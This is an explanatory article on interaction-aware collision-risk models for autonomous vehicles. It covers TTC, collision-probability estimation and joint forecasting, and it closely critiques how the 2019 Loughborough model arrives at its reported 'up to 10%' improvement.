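# Interaction-aware collision prediction for autonomous vehicles: the models, their reported gains and what the tests show

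## What a collision probability is, and what makes a model interaction-aware

Collision prediction estimates how likely a vehicle is to hit something in the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs this estimate continuously. Its sensors detect nearby cars, a prediction module forecasts where each will go, and a planning module picks a path that stays clear of them. Driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars use similar estimates to decide when to sound a warning or apply the brakes. An interaction-aware model takes into account that drivers respond to one another when it forecasts where they will go.

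Researchers describe a traffic scene from the point of view of one vehicle, the ego vehicle. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the vehicle whose behaviour one wants to control and study. In work on risk, it is the vehicle whose danger a model estimates. Mixed traffic is traffic in which autonomous and human-driven vehicles share the road, though Crosato and colleagues also use the phrase for streets where vehicles and pedestrians mix. They say two road users heading for the same piece of road interact if each would have behaved differently without the other. They also count some cases without conflict as interaction, such as when a driver changes plan on seeing the indicator of a car in another lane.

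### Three families of motion model

Any estimate of collision risk depends on a motion model, a rule for predicting where vehicles will be from where they are now. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) sorts these models into three families by what each assumes determines a vehicle's movement.

In a physics-based model, a vehicle's movement depends only on the laws of physics. The simplest version keeps the present speed and heading constant, while others hold the acceleration or the rate of turn constant. Many add a Kalman filter, which predicts the vehicle's state, corrects the prediction with the next sensor reading, and represents the remaining uncertainty as a bell curve. A single bell curve is a poor fit for a car that might either turn left or go straight on. Lefèvre and colleagues consider physics-based models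 useful only for predictions less than a second ahead, because they don't anticipate a driver slowing for a junction or for the car in front.

A manoeuvre-based model uses the car's speed, lane position and indicators to work out whether the driver means to stop, turn, change lane or carry on, then predicts a matching path. Some versions compare the car's path so far with a library of typical paths, which limits them to junctions with layouts similar to those the library covers. Manoeuvre-based models predict further ahead than models based on physics alone, but they treat each vehicle as moving independently of the others. That assumption is false at junctions, where priority rules oblige drivers to watch one another.

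In an interaction-aware model, each vehicle's predicted movement depends on what the other vehicles do. Lefèvre and colleagues found only a few such models in 2014. Some kept the library of typical paths but gave less weight to any pair of paths that led to an unavoidable collision, assuming that drivers avoid collisions when they can. Most used a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN), a probability model of linked variables that change over time, some of which, such as a driver's intention, can't be observed directly. In Lefèvre's own DBN, the positions of the other cars and the traffic rules determine what a driver ought to do, which in turn influences what the driver intends.

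The drawback was the amount of computation. The number of vehicle pairs grows with the square of the number of vehicles, so some researchers let the surrounding traffic affect one vehicle of interest but not the other way round. Lefèvre and colleagues judged that computing every possible path in this way was too slow for real-time use. That judgement is now out of date, as Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, where they ran neural networks that forecast a whole scene at once in 16 to 23 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card.

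Recent papers tend to classify models by technique instead. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) divides them into physics-based models, classical machine learning and deep learning. *A Comparative Study of Graph Neural Network Layer Selection for Interaction Modelling* (2026) divides them into physics-based and machine-learning models. Within the machine-learning group, it distinguishes networks that represent the scene as a graph, with vehicles as points and their influence on each other as links. Both DBNs and neural networks can be built with or without interaction-awareness, so a model's technique doesn't determine whether it is interaction-aware.

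### Time-to-collision

The most widely used measure of danger involves no probability at all. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. Hayward introduced it in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). For one car following another, *From Words to Collisions* (2025) gives the formula as

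$$\text{TTC} = \frac{x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} - L}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

where $x$ is position along the road, $v$ is speed and $L$ is a vehicle length. The top line is the gap between the bumpers and the bottom line is the speed at which it closes. If the ego vehicle does 25 metres per second and the car 30 metres in front does 15, the TTC is 3 seconds.

TTC is a surrogate safety measure, a quantity that lets people judge danger without waiting for crashes. Lefèvre and colleagues explain that emergency braking systems compare the TTC with the time the car needs to stop, and that warning systems add the driver's reaction time to that stopping time.

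The general definition of time to collision (TTC), given in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), is the shortest time until the distance between two vehicles' predicted positions reaches zero, or infinity if their predicted paths never meet. TTC therefore has the weaknesses of the motion model used to predict those positions, which in practice usually assumes constant speed. For example, two cars both travelling at 30 metres per second with three metres between them have an infinite TTC because the gap isn't closing, though most people would not call that safe.

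### From predicted paths to a probability

A collision probability accounts for many possible futures instead of assuming one. In *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017) simulated a car ten metres in front of the ego vehicle, with the gap closing at two metres per second on average, which gives a time to collision (TTC) of five seconds. They varied the car's starting state and acceleration at random across three million simulated paths. Slightly more than 60% of these hit the ego vehicle within six seconds, a probability that the TTC alone does not provide.

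The definition itself is simple, and Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, a paper on remote operators who help self-driving cars, give it explicitly. The collision probability at a given time is the chance that the area the ego vehicle occupies overlaps the area another vehicle occupies. To compute it, take the other car's possible positions and headings at that time, pick out all those that would put some part of it on top of the ego vehicle, and add up their probabilities. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, write this as an integral:

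$$P(\text{collision}) = \int_{A} p(x, y, \theta)\; dx\, dy\, d\theta$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the other car's position relative to the ego vehicle, $\theta$ is its heading, $p$ is the probability density that the motion model supplies, and $A$ is the set of all positions and headings at which the two footprints overlap. Tolksdorf and colleagues reserve "risk" for the expected severity, which weights each possible impact by how severe it would be. Many other authors use "risk" and "collision probability" interchangeably.

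The integral rarely has an exact solution, but it can be approximated. Covering each car with one or more circles simplifies the geometry but overstates the probability, because the circles extend beyond the bodywork. Another method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws many possible paths for the other car at random and calculates the fraction in which the cars touch. This works for any shape of car and any spread of paths, but it is slow. In *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, Weiss and Behl (2025) drew 2,000 paths per encounter and checked each at 128 moments over six seconds. This took 55 milliseconds, compared with one millisecond for their approximate formula.

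Sampling also estimates the probability of rare events poorly. With 2,000 paths, the estimate of a 50% probability will be within about two percentage points of the true value 95% of the time, but a probability of one in 100,000 will nearly always be estimated as zero. For that reason, *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) uses an interacting particle system, which copies the simulated runs that have come nearest to a collision and continues from those, concentrating the computation on runs where a collision is more likely.

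The integral above gives the probability of overlap at a single moment, but a driver or planning module needs the probability of a collision over a period of time. Altendorfer and Wilkmann ask, "What is the probability of collision within the next three seconds?" Adding up the probabilities at each moment doesn't answer this. Suppose the other car has ten equally likely paths, and only one of them makes it overlap the ego vehicle, at each of ten successive checks. The probability of a collision is 10%, but adding the ten checks gives 100%. Treating them as independent gives $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and checking more often pushes this figure towards 100% although the true probability is still 10%.

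Weiss and Behl measured the error from treating time steps as independent in 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One simulation, using the sampled probability as the reference value. The formula that assumes independence was off by 0.450 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own method was off by 0.065. Racing cars run side by side for seconds at a time, so the error on ordinary roads may well be smaller. The reference came from a spread of paths that the researchers drew around each recorded path, so the test checks the arithmetic but can't show whether the spread resembles what real drivers do.

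Altendorfer and Wilkmann count entries instead of overlaps. At each moment, they compute the rate at which possible paths cross the ego vehicle's outline from outside to inside. Rates, unlike probabilities, can validly be summed over time. The sum is the expected number of entries, which is an upper limit on the probability of at least one entry. In a simulation of ten million paths, about 4.5 million entered the outline and only 8,772 of those entered twice, so in that scene the upper limit was almost equal to the true probability.

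### Two cars at a merge

When two vehicles' futures are both uncertain, it also matters whether they are forecast separately or jointly. A marginal forecast gives the probabilities for one vehicle's future, while a joint forecast gives the probabilities for combinations of futures. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) represents separate forecasts as a product, $p(s_1)\,p(s_2)\cdots p(s_n)$, where $s_i$ is the future of vehicle $i$, and a joint forecast as a single distribution, $p(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$. Each term in the product may still depend on the other vehicles' past movements, so a model can be interaction-aware in its inputs and still forecast the vehicles' futures as independent of one another.

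Suppose two cars, A and B, are approaching a point where their lanes merge. Each goes with probability 0.5 and otherwise waits. If both go, they collide. The table shows three ways to assign probabilities to the four combinations of going and waiting.

| Outcome | Cars independent | Drivers give way to each other | Drivers tend to make the same move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
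| B goes, A waits | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Both go (collision) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Neither goes | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

In every column, cars A and B each go with probability 0.5, so a model that forecasts the cars separately would produce the same two forecasts in all three cases. Yet the collision probability is 25% if the cars are independent and 2% if the drivers give way to each other. In general, when each car goes with probability 0.5, the probability that both go can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

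Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people drive a simulated merge, viewed from above. Each person controlled one car's speed, neither had right of way, and the cars would collide in every trial if both kept their initial speeds. When neither car had a head start or a speed advantage, the two drivers went first about equally often. If each had decided whether to go first by tossing a separate coin, about 22 or 23 of the 90 trials would have ended in a collision. Only five did, so the drivers' choices were clearly far from independent. A constant-speed forecast would have predicted a collision in all 90. Across all eleven starting conditions, 28 of 990 trials ended in a collision, just under 3%. These figures should not be read as collision rates on real roads, because participants who collided faced a 20-second wait and no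 risk of injury.

Interaction can raise risk as well. The last column of the table fits two polite drivers who both slow down, see each other slowing, and both set off again. *Risk of Cascading Collisions in Network of Vehicles with Delayed Communication* (2023) calculates the risk that one pair of vehicles in a platoon collides given that another pair already has. A model that predicts each vehicle separately cannot represent the effect of the first collision on the second. These cases also count against the older method of assigning a lower probability to every pair of paths that leads to a collision. Drivers avoid collisions when they can in nearly every encounter, but a risk model needs to identify the few encounters where they don't.

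Some risk estimators deliberately assume that vehicles move independently. *Parallel Multi-Hypothesis Algorithm for Criticality Estimation in Traffic and Collision Avoidance* (2020) multiplies the probabilities of the vehicles' separate paths for speed. Conditional probabilities would stop the algorithm running in parallel, and its designers expected them to bring only a marginal benefit. That expectation holds for a car approaching a parked van, which won't respond to the car, but at a merge, assuming independence can make the estimated collision probability wrong by a factor of twelve.

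The obvious remedy is to forecast the vehicles jointly, but this is hard to do well. If a model offers six possible futures for each of eight vehicles, there are about 1.7 million combinations, and Ngiam, Caine and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scene Transformer* that many of them are inconsistent, with vehicles driving through each other. Konstantinidis and colleagues compared several ways of dealing with this, using one open-source network and 250,000 recorded traffic scenes. The simplest needs no retraining. It keeps the separate forecasts and ranks combinations by multiplying the confidence in each. At the merge above, all four combinations score 0.25, so this ranking can't distinguish a collision from a merge in which one vehicle yields. It was also the slowest method to run, at about 32 milliseconds, because the ranking takes time. Its predicted vehicles collided with each other at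 a rate of 0.0094, compared with 0.0085 for the best jointly trained network. Several generative networks, which sample whole scenes at random, had higher collision rates, from 0.0114 to 0.0165, even though their predicted positions were the most accurate.

So a model can predict positions accurately without predicting interactions realistically. Most methods still aim chiefly at a low average error in predicted position, according to *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that, in forecasting how people move, scores computed one agent at a time can hide inconsistencies between agents. In the merge example, all three columns of the table would get the same score on any measure computed one car at a time.

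### How to score a prediction

Suppose a model is run on 10,000 moments of traffic, of which 100 turn out to be dangerous, and raises an alarm whenever its estimated collision probability exceeds a threshold. The counts are invented, but the imbalance between dangerous and safe moments is typical of the problem.

| | Dangerous moments | Safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 198 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,702 |

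Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the model detects, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe cases in which it raises no alarm, here 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 278, or 29%. Overall accuracy is nearly 98%, but a model that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of cases in the test. If we test the same model at the same threshold on 100 dangerous and 100 safe moments, recall is still 80% and specificity still 98%. That gives 80 correct alarms and 2 false ones, so precision rises from 29% to 98%. Researchers often balance their test data like this for good practical reasons, but the resulting precision is a poor guide to how often the alarm would be right on a road.

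The results also depend on the threshold, since a lower one catches more dangerous cases but raises more false alarms. People therefore plot precision against recall for every threshold and measure the area under the curve, which avoids judging a model on one arbitrary setting. A perfect model scores 1. A model that assigns its scores at random gets roughly the share of dangerous cases in the data, which is 0.01 in the table and 0.5 in the balanced version. An area of 0.6 would therefore be impressive on the data in the table but poor on the balanced version.

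None of these measures shows whether a model is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the events it gives a 10% probability actually happen. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would not change the order of the cases or the area under the curve, but the probabilities would then be too low. The independent model of the merge is badly calibrated if the drivers do give way to each other, because it gives a 25% probability to an event that happens 2% of the time. A good ranking with a well-chosen threshold may be enough for a warning light, but a planning module that weighs a small chance of collision against a delay needs calibrated probabilities, as does a company that wants to state how safe its cars are.

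### Crashes, near-crashes and conflicts

Tests differ in which events they count as "dangerous" in such a table. A crash is physical contact. In a near-crash, someone avoids contact only by a sudden evasive action, such as hard braking or a swerve. A traffic conflict is an encounter that would end in a collision unless someone reacted, and researchers usually identify it by a threshold, such as a very short TTC. Conflicts far outnumber crashes. In the merging experiment, all 990 trials began as conflicts and 28 ended in a crash.

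Crashes are so rare that most researchers reasonably train and test models on conflicts or near-crashes instead. If they label an event a conflict because its time to collision (TTC) is short, a good score shows that the model can predict short TTCs. Only crash data can show whether it can also predict crashes.

A model that assumes everyone keeps their present speed in effect estimates the chance of a collision if nobody reacts. An interaction-aware model may include those reactions, in which case its probability for the same scene should be much lower. Both estimates can be correct, but the constant-speed estimate will look far too high when compared with crash records, and the interaction-aware estimate might look too low when compared with a list of conflicts.

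Interpreting a reported gain requires knowing the baseline, the metric and the test data. This applies to the much-cited 2019 claim that an interaction-aware model did "up to 10%" better in collision-prone traffic. Weiss and Behl report that their method cut the average error by 77%, but that figure is the mean over five competing methods. The cut was 86% against the weakest and 52% against the strongest. Among the networks that Konstantinidis and colleagues compared, the one with the most accurate positions was 18.1% better than the recombined separate forecasts at predicting vehicles' final positions, but its predicted vehicles collided with each other 63% more often. The precision of the model in the table of alarms more than tripled when most of the safe moments were discarded.

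## The 2019 Loughborough model: nearby vehicles combined with traffic conditions

The "up to 10%" claim comes from a model that combines two kinds of risk estimate. Roboticists usually estimate vehicle-level risk, the danger that a particular nearby vehicle poses to the ego vehicle. Traffic engineers estimate network-level risk, the danger of the traffic on a whole road segment. Katrakazas (2017) set out to combine the two in a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, *Developing an advanced collision risk model for autonomous vehicles*. Katrakazas, Quddus and Chen (2019) then published the model in *A new integrated collision risk assessment methodology for autonomous vehicles*. They based its basic structure on a DBN that Stéphanie Lefèvre had designed for road junctions.

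### Lefèvre's network for junctions

The network in Lefèvre's (2012) thesis, *Risk estimation at road intersections for connected vehicle safety applications*, compares what each driver intends to do with what the traffic rules and the other vehicles require. It treats a mismatch as danger, without predicting every vehicle's path. This suits junctions, where driver error causes 89% of accidents, according to *Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2012).

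Suppose car A is approaching a give-way line while car B, which has priority, approaches on the main road. If the gap in front of B is too short, A's driver should stop. If A's speed suggests that the driver intends to carry on anyway, the situation is dangerous, and the network can detect this without working out where the two cars would meet.

A DBN of this kind normally has three layers. The context layer holds what can't be observed directly, such as the manoeuvre a driver intends. The physical layer holds each vehicle's true position, heading and speed, and the observation layer holds noisy sensor readings of these quantities. Each vehicle's context depends on the previous context and physical state of every vehicle in the scene. Lefèvre added a variable for the manoeuvre the driver is expected to make.

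Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2013) give the calculation in *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety*. To find out whether a driver should stop, they project each car forward at constant speed to the junction and pick out the shortest gap in the priority traffic. A statistical model of the gaps that drivers accept then gives the probability that this one is too short. To track what the driver intends, they assume that a driver who already meant to do the expected thing will do it with probability 0.9. If the previous intention and the present expectation disagree, going and stopping get 0.5 each. They chose the 0.9 by hand and say that it should ideally come from data. The risk is

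$$P(\text{driver intends to go, and should stop} \mid \text{all sensor readings so far})$$

and the system issues a warning when this exceeds 0.3 for any vehicle.

An exact solution is impractical, so a particle filter estimates the hidden variables. It keeps many random guesses about their values, gives more weight to those that fit each new sensor reading, and drops the rest. With 400 guesses for two vehicles, it ran ten times a second on an ordinary PC. In simulations of 240 junction collisions and 240 safe crossings, it detected every collision, gave at least two seconds' warning in 80% of them, and raised no false alarms. However, the cars in the safe crossings always passed at least three seconds apart, so the test included no close calls that might have set off a false alarm.

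### The added layer

Katrakazas and colleagues objected that such networks have many parameters to tune and that most rely on vehicles sharing their positions and speeds by radio, as the two cars in Lefèvre's field trials did. To address this, they added information that road operators already collect. Detectors in the road surface measure speed, flow and occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is over the detector). Traffic engineers train a classifier to distinguish readings taken just before a collision from readings taken at the same place in normal conditions. Any type of classifier can be used, and the conference version, *A new methodology for collision risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (2017), used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

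The 2019 model splits the context layer in two. The upper part, written CRN, is the network-level risk of a road segment 300 to 500 metres long. It has two values, safe and collision-prone, and every vehicle on the segment shares the same one. The lower part, written CRV, is the vehicle-level risk, which has four possible values for each nearby vehicle:

| | Safe traffic | Collision-prone traffic |
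|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle drives safely** | safe driving, safe traffic | safe driving, collision-prone traffic |
| **Vehicle drives dangerously** | dangerous driving, safe traffic | dangerous driving, collision-prone traffic |

Users of the model can define "dangerous" as they like. The vehicle's kinematics $K$ (true position, heading and speed) and the sensor readings $Z$ are below these two layers.

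The joint distribution assigns a probability to every possible history of all four layers, for $N$ vehicles over $T$ time steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{CRN}, \text{CRV}, K, Z)_{0:T} = {} & P(\text{CRN}, \text{CRV}, K, Z)_0 \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{CRN}^n_t) \\
& \times P(\text{CRV}^n_t \mid \mathbf{CRV}_{t-1}, \mathbf{K}_{t-1}, \text{CRN}^n_t) \\
& \times P(K^n_t \mid \text{CRV}^n_{t-1}, K^n_{t-1}, \text{CRV}^n_t) \\
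& \times P(Z^n_t \mid K^n_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Bold letters stand for all the vehicles together. The formula multiplies the probability of the initial state by four factors for each vehicle at each step. These are the probabilities of the traffic condition; of the vehicle being dangerous, given the traffic condition and what every vehicle was doing a moment earlier; of its movement, given how dangerously it is driving; and of the sensor readings, given its movement.

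The kinematics and sensor factors follow Lefèvre's closely. Katrakazas and colleagues propose a bicycle model for the movement, which merges each pair of wheels into one, with normally distributed errors. They propose a Student's t-distribution for the sensors because it copes better with outliers. But the 2019 model drops Lefèvre's variable for the expected manoeuvre, so the network represents whether a vehicle is in a dangerous state but not what its driver should be doing instead.

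The model computes the probability that vehicle $n$ is in either of the two dangerous states, given the traffic condition and the sensor readings so far. When this probability exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, the ego vehicle treats vehicle $n$ as a threat. It is not a collision probability in the sense of the overlap integral, because it doesn't use the outline of either car or a time horizon.

### From sensor readings to a number

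The probability that a vehicle is dangerous comes from a short calculation. A Kalman filter first estimates the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. From the relative position $\Delta p$ and relative velocity $\Delta v$ of the ego vehicle and a neighbour come two quantities:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\Delta p \cdot \Delta v}{\Delta v \cdot \Delta v} \qquad\qquad \delta = \sqrt{\Delta p \cdot \Delta p - \text{TTC}\,(\Delta p \cdot \Delta v)}$$

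This TTC is the time until the two vehicles are closest if neither changes velocity, and $\delta$ is the distance between them at that moment. The TTC flag, $f_K$, is 1 if the TTC is below a critical value and 0 otherwise.

The flag doesn't use $\delta$, which is a weakness when the cars are in different lanes. Suppose the ego vehicle is overtaking a car five metres ahead in the next lane, closing at five metres per second. The TTC is one second, and $\delta$ is about 3.5 metres, the width of a lane. A critical value of 1.5 seconds would flag this routine overtaking as dangerous. Katrakazas and colleagues suggest the threshold for rear-end collisions, where this problem doesn't arise, so an implementation would also need to check the lane.

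The previous-danger flag, $f_{CRV}$, is 1 if any vehicle within sensor range was dangerous at the previous moment, and 0 if all were safe.

The traffic coefficient, $f_{CRN}$, comes from the classifier's test scores. The scores used depend on the classifier's current output and the previous-danger flag. The right-hand column gives the values for one of the paper's classifiers, which labels 30 seconds of traffic readings by comparing them with the most similar earlier cases. It had an accuracy of 77.56%, a recall of 77.14% and a specificity of 77.71%.

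| Classifier's verdict | Any vehicle dangerous a moment ago? | Traffic coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-prone | Yes | (accuracy + recall) / 2 | 0.774 |
| Collision-prone | No | 1 − specificity | 0.223 |
| Safe | Yes | 1 − recall | 0.229 |
| Safe | No | 1 − (accuracy + specificity) / 2 | 0.224 |

The final step adds everything up and divides by three times the number of vehicles sensed:

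$$P(\text{CRV}^n_t = \text{dangerous}) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_{K_n} + \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_{CRV_n} + f_{CRN}}{3N}$$

Katrakazas and colleagues chose $3N$ to keep the result between 0 and 1. Their example is a scene in which one vehicle poses a threat and each of the three terms is at most 1. The next table applies the formula to such a scene, using the coefficients above.

| Vehicles sensed | Collision-prone traffic | Safe traffic |
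|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The dangerous car does the same thing in every row, but its estimated danger falls by a factor of ten because nine harmless cars have come into range. Katrakazas and colleagues comment that a dangerous vehicle is easier to pick out when there are few others, but the formula gives every vehicle in the scene the same probability, whether it is about to hit the ego vehicle or is 100 metres behind, because its right-hand side is a sum over the whole scene. The result is closer to an average danger level for the scene than to the probability that a particular vehicle is dangerous. The researchers concede that their probabilities were too low and blame their assumptions and the lack of detailed vehicle data, but dividing by $3N$ would have produced low values even with perfect data.

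It is somewhat unclear how many times to count the previous-danger flag, because it describes the whole scene but the formula sums it over vehicles. The table counts it once, consistent with the explanation of the divisor. Counting it for every vehicle would raise the bottom-left figure from 0.09 to 0.39.

The previous-danger flag must also be either 0 or 1, but the formula gives a probability. The natural way to convert one into the other is a threshold, and Katrakazas and colleagues mention 65% as an example of when to issue a warning. If a single car has just become dangerous in collision-prone traffic, its TTC flag is 1, the previous-danger flag is still 0 and the coefficient is 0.223, which gives an estimate of 0.41. Because that is below 65%, the previous-danger flag would stay at 0 and the estimate at 0.41, however long the car kept closing in. This didn't happen in their invented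 scenarios because they set both flags to 1 from the start of the danger.

### Test scores in place of probabilities

The traffic coefficient represents the probability that the road is dangerous. When the classifier predicts "collision-prone", Katrakazas and colleagues set that probability to the average of the classifier's accuracy and recall. When it predicts "safe", they set the probability that the road is safe to the average of its accuracy and specificity.

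Weighting the verdict this way can be defended, since a better classifier then counts for more when it detects danger. The paper also describes the traffic layer as a "hint", which needn't be exact. But the model needs precision here rather than recall, and precision depends on how common danger is.

The 30-second classifier used simulated motorway data with 7,800 conflicts and 23,400 safe cases, so a quarter of the cases were dangerous. The table compares the model's figures with the correct ones for that mix and for a road where 1% of periods are dangerous. The 1% is invented, but danger on a real motorway is certainly rarer than one period in four.

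| Probability that the road is dangerous | In the model | If 25% of periods are dangerous | If 1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a "collision-prone" verdict | 77% | 54% | 3% |
| After a "safe" verdict | 22% | 9% | 0.3% |

So the model would overstate the danger in every case, by a factor of more than 20 on the road where danger is rare. A fixed score also gives every alarm the same weight, whether the traffic only just resembled the dangerous cases or matched them closely. The Gaussian process classifier that Katrakazas and colleagues used on data from Athens produces a probability for each case. They could have checked the calibration of those probabilities and used them directly.

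When no vehicle was dangerous a moment ago, collision-prone traffic raises the estimate only if the classifier's specificity is lower than its accuracy, which happens only when its recall is higher than its specificity. The Athens classifier had a recall of 68.86%, a specificity of 91.71% and an accuracy of 83.95%, so its coefficient is 0.083 in collision-prone traffic and 0.122 in safe traffic. The formula therefore gives a higher estimate for safe traffic in this case. Katrakazas and colleagues entered 0.122 for collision-prone traffic as well in their worked example, which hides the reversal. With the 30-second classifier, three of the four coefficients lie between 0.22 and 0.23, so the traffic classification changes the estimate much only when a vehicle has already been behaving dangerously.

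### How the other vehicles enter

The full network is interaction-aware. Whether a vehicle is dangerous depends on the previous state of every vehicle, and its movement depends on whether it is dangerous.

The formula that produces the estimates is much simpler. Other vehicles enter it through the sums and the previous-danger flag, which records that a vehicle was dangerous but not which vehicle it was or which one it endangered. Each TTC is calculated for the ego vehicle and one neighbour, assuming both keep a constant velocity. If two cars ahead are about to hit each other, neither car's TTC with the ego vehicle is necessarily short, so the estimate may not rise until the wreck is in the ego vehicle's path.

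Katrakazas and colleagues give a good example of interaction when they describe the standard three-layer network. The ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a motorway, and the driver of a car in the left lane wants to move across. The ego vehicle could slow down or move right, but a car on the right makes slowing down more likely. A context layer whose values are manoeuvres can represent this. The context in their own model has only the four combinations of safe and dangerous, so it cannot represent slowing down or moving right.

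At the merge described earlier, the calculation would give the same answer whether the drivers tend to give way to each other or to set off together. Lefèvre's network includes at least one relationship between particular vehicles, which is which vehicle must yield to the other and whether the gap is long enough.

### How much of the network ran

Katrakazas and colleagues, like Lefèvre, say that exact inference is not practical. They propose particle filters but didn't run one. They tested only the top of the network, where the traffic and vehicle-level layers meet, and took the state of the vehicles as given. In the artificial scenarios, they assumed a dangerous vehicle and set its flags to 1. In the test on real driving, they calculated the TTC from radar and satellite positioning, marked vehicles below 1.5 seconds as hazardous, and assumed that the kinematics of those vehicles were dangerous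 too, so one measurement set both flags. They used the traffic simulation to provide data for the classifiers and did not run the network inside it. The reported results therefore did not involve the bicycle model, the sensor model or the tracking of hidden states over time.

The traffic layer also updates less often than the rest of the model. Road operators publish averages over periods from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, while the test car's radar refreshed about 15 times a second. Katrakazas and colleagues therefore treat the traffic condition as known and keep it fixed until the next average arrives. The same condition applies to about 450 radar readings with 30-second data and about 4,500 with 5-minute data. In those 5 minutes, a queue could form and clear before the traffic condition is updated.

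All these tests compared the vehicle-level estimate with and without the traffic layer. The paper gives no separate formula for the version without it. Both versions include the TTC and previous-danger flags, so the reported gain of up to 10% is the effect of adding traffic information. None of the tests compared the model with Lefèvre's network or with a non-interactive baseline, such as a forecast that treats each vehicle separately, so the figure doesn't show how much an interaction-aware model gains over one that ignores interaction.

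## Where the "up to 10%" improvement comes from

The "up to 10%" figure comes from the 2019 abstract in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, where Katrakazas and colleagues report "an enhancement of the interaction-aware model by up to 10%" in collision-prone traffic. The same sentence in the accepted manuscript has 9%, as do the results and the conclusion. In the abstract of the 2017 thesis, Katrakazas puts the gain at 9–14%. In the abstract of the conference version, Katrakazas and colleagues give no percentage and describe the traffic classifier only as a "supplementary hint".

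All of these percentages describe changes in the model's estimate of the probability that a nearby vehicle is dangerous. That probability rose by as much as 9% when the researchers told the model that the traffic was collision-prone. The test could not have measured whether the model caught more dangerous vehicles or made more accurate predictions, because the researchers decided which vehicles were dangerous and gave the same decisions to the versions with and without the traffic layer. Readers could easily mistake the "enhancement" for a 10% gain in detection or accuracy, especially since the manuscript's conclusion describes a higher probability of "identifying" a threat.

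### Simulated traffic on the M62

The classifiers that supply the traffic layer learned mostly from simulated traffic. Katrakazas, Quddus and Chen (2017) explain why in *A simulation study of predicting real-time conflict-prone traffic conditions*. Training on real collisions depends on the times recorded in a national collision database, which are sometimes wrong. If a recorded time is a few minutes late, the readings labelled as before the collision may show the queue that formed behind it, and the classifier learns to recognise the aftermath. In a simulation, the time of every event is exact. Simulated vehicles don't crash realistically, though, so the researchers used traffic conflicts instead.

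The simulation covered 4.52 kilometres of the M62 motorway in England, between junctions 25 and 26, and used real traffic data from 2012 and 2013. VISSIM simulated the vehicles' movements, and the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM) searched their paths for conflicts. An encounter counted as a conflict if the time to collision (TTC) fell below 1.3 seconds and the post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, fell below 1 second.

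Katrakazas and colleagues ran the simulation four times. For each conflict in one run, they took the readings from the nearest upstream detector and its neighbours as a dangerous case. They took the readings from the same detector in the other three runs as safe cases if there had been no conflict nearby. Repeating this for each run produced the 7,800 conflicts and 23,400 safe cases. The one-to-three ratio comes from this design and does not reflect how often the M62 is dangerous.

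They did check the simulation against the real road. For traffic volume they used the GEH statistic, a standard measure of the gap between simulated and observed flow:

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{(V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{obs}})^2}{(V_{\text{sim}} + V_{\text{obs}})/2}}$$

Here $V$ is the number of vehicles per hour. Under American federal guidelines, the GEH value should be below 5 in more than 85% of cases. For example, a simulated flow of 4,000 vehicles an hour and a real flow of 3,700 give a value of 4.8. The simulation's value was 5 or more in 13.2% of intervals for 2012 and 9.4% for 2013, and its travel times were off by more than 15% in 13.2% and 11.3% of intervals. It narrowly met both standards. The researchers kept the intervals with GEH values between 5 and 10 and attributed those values to the coarse 15-minute input data.

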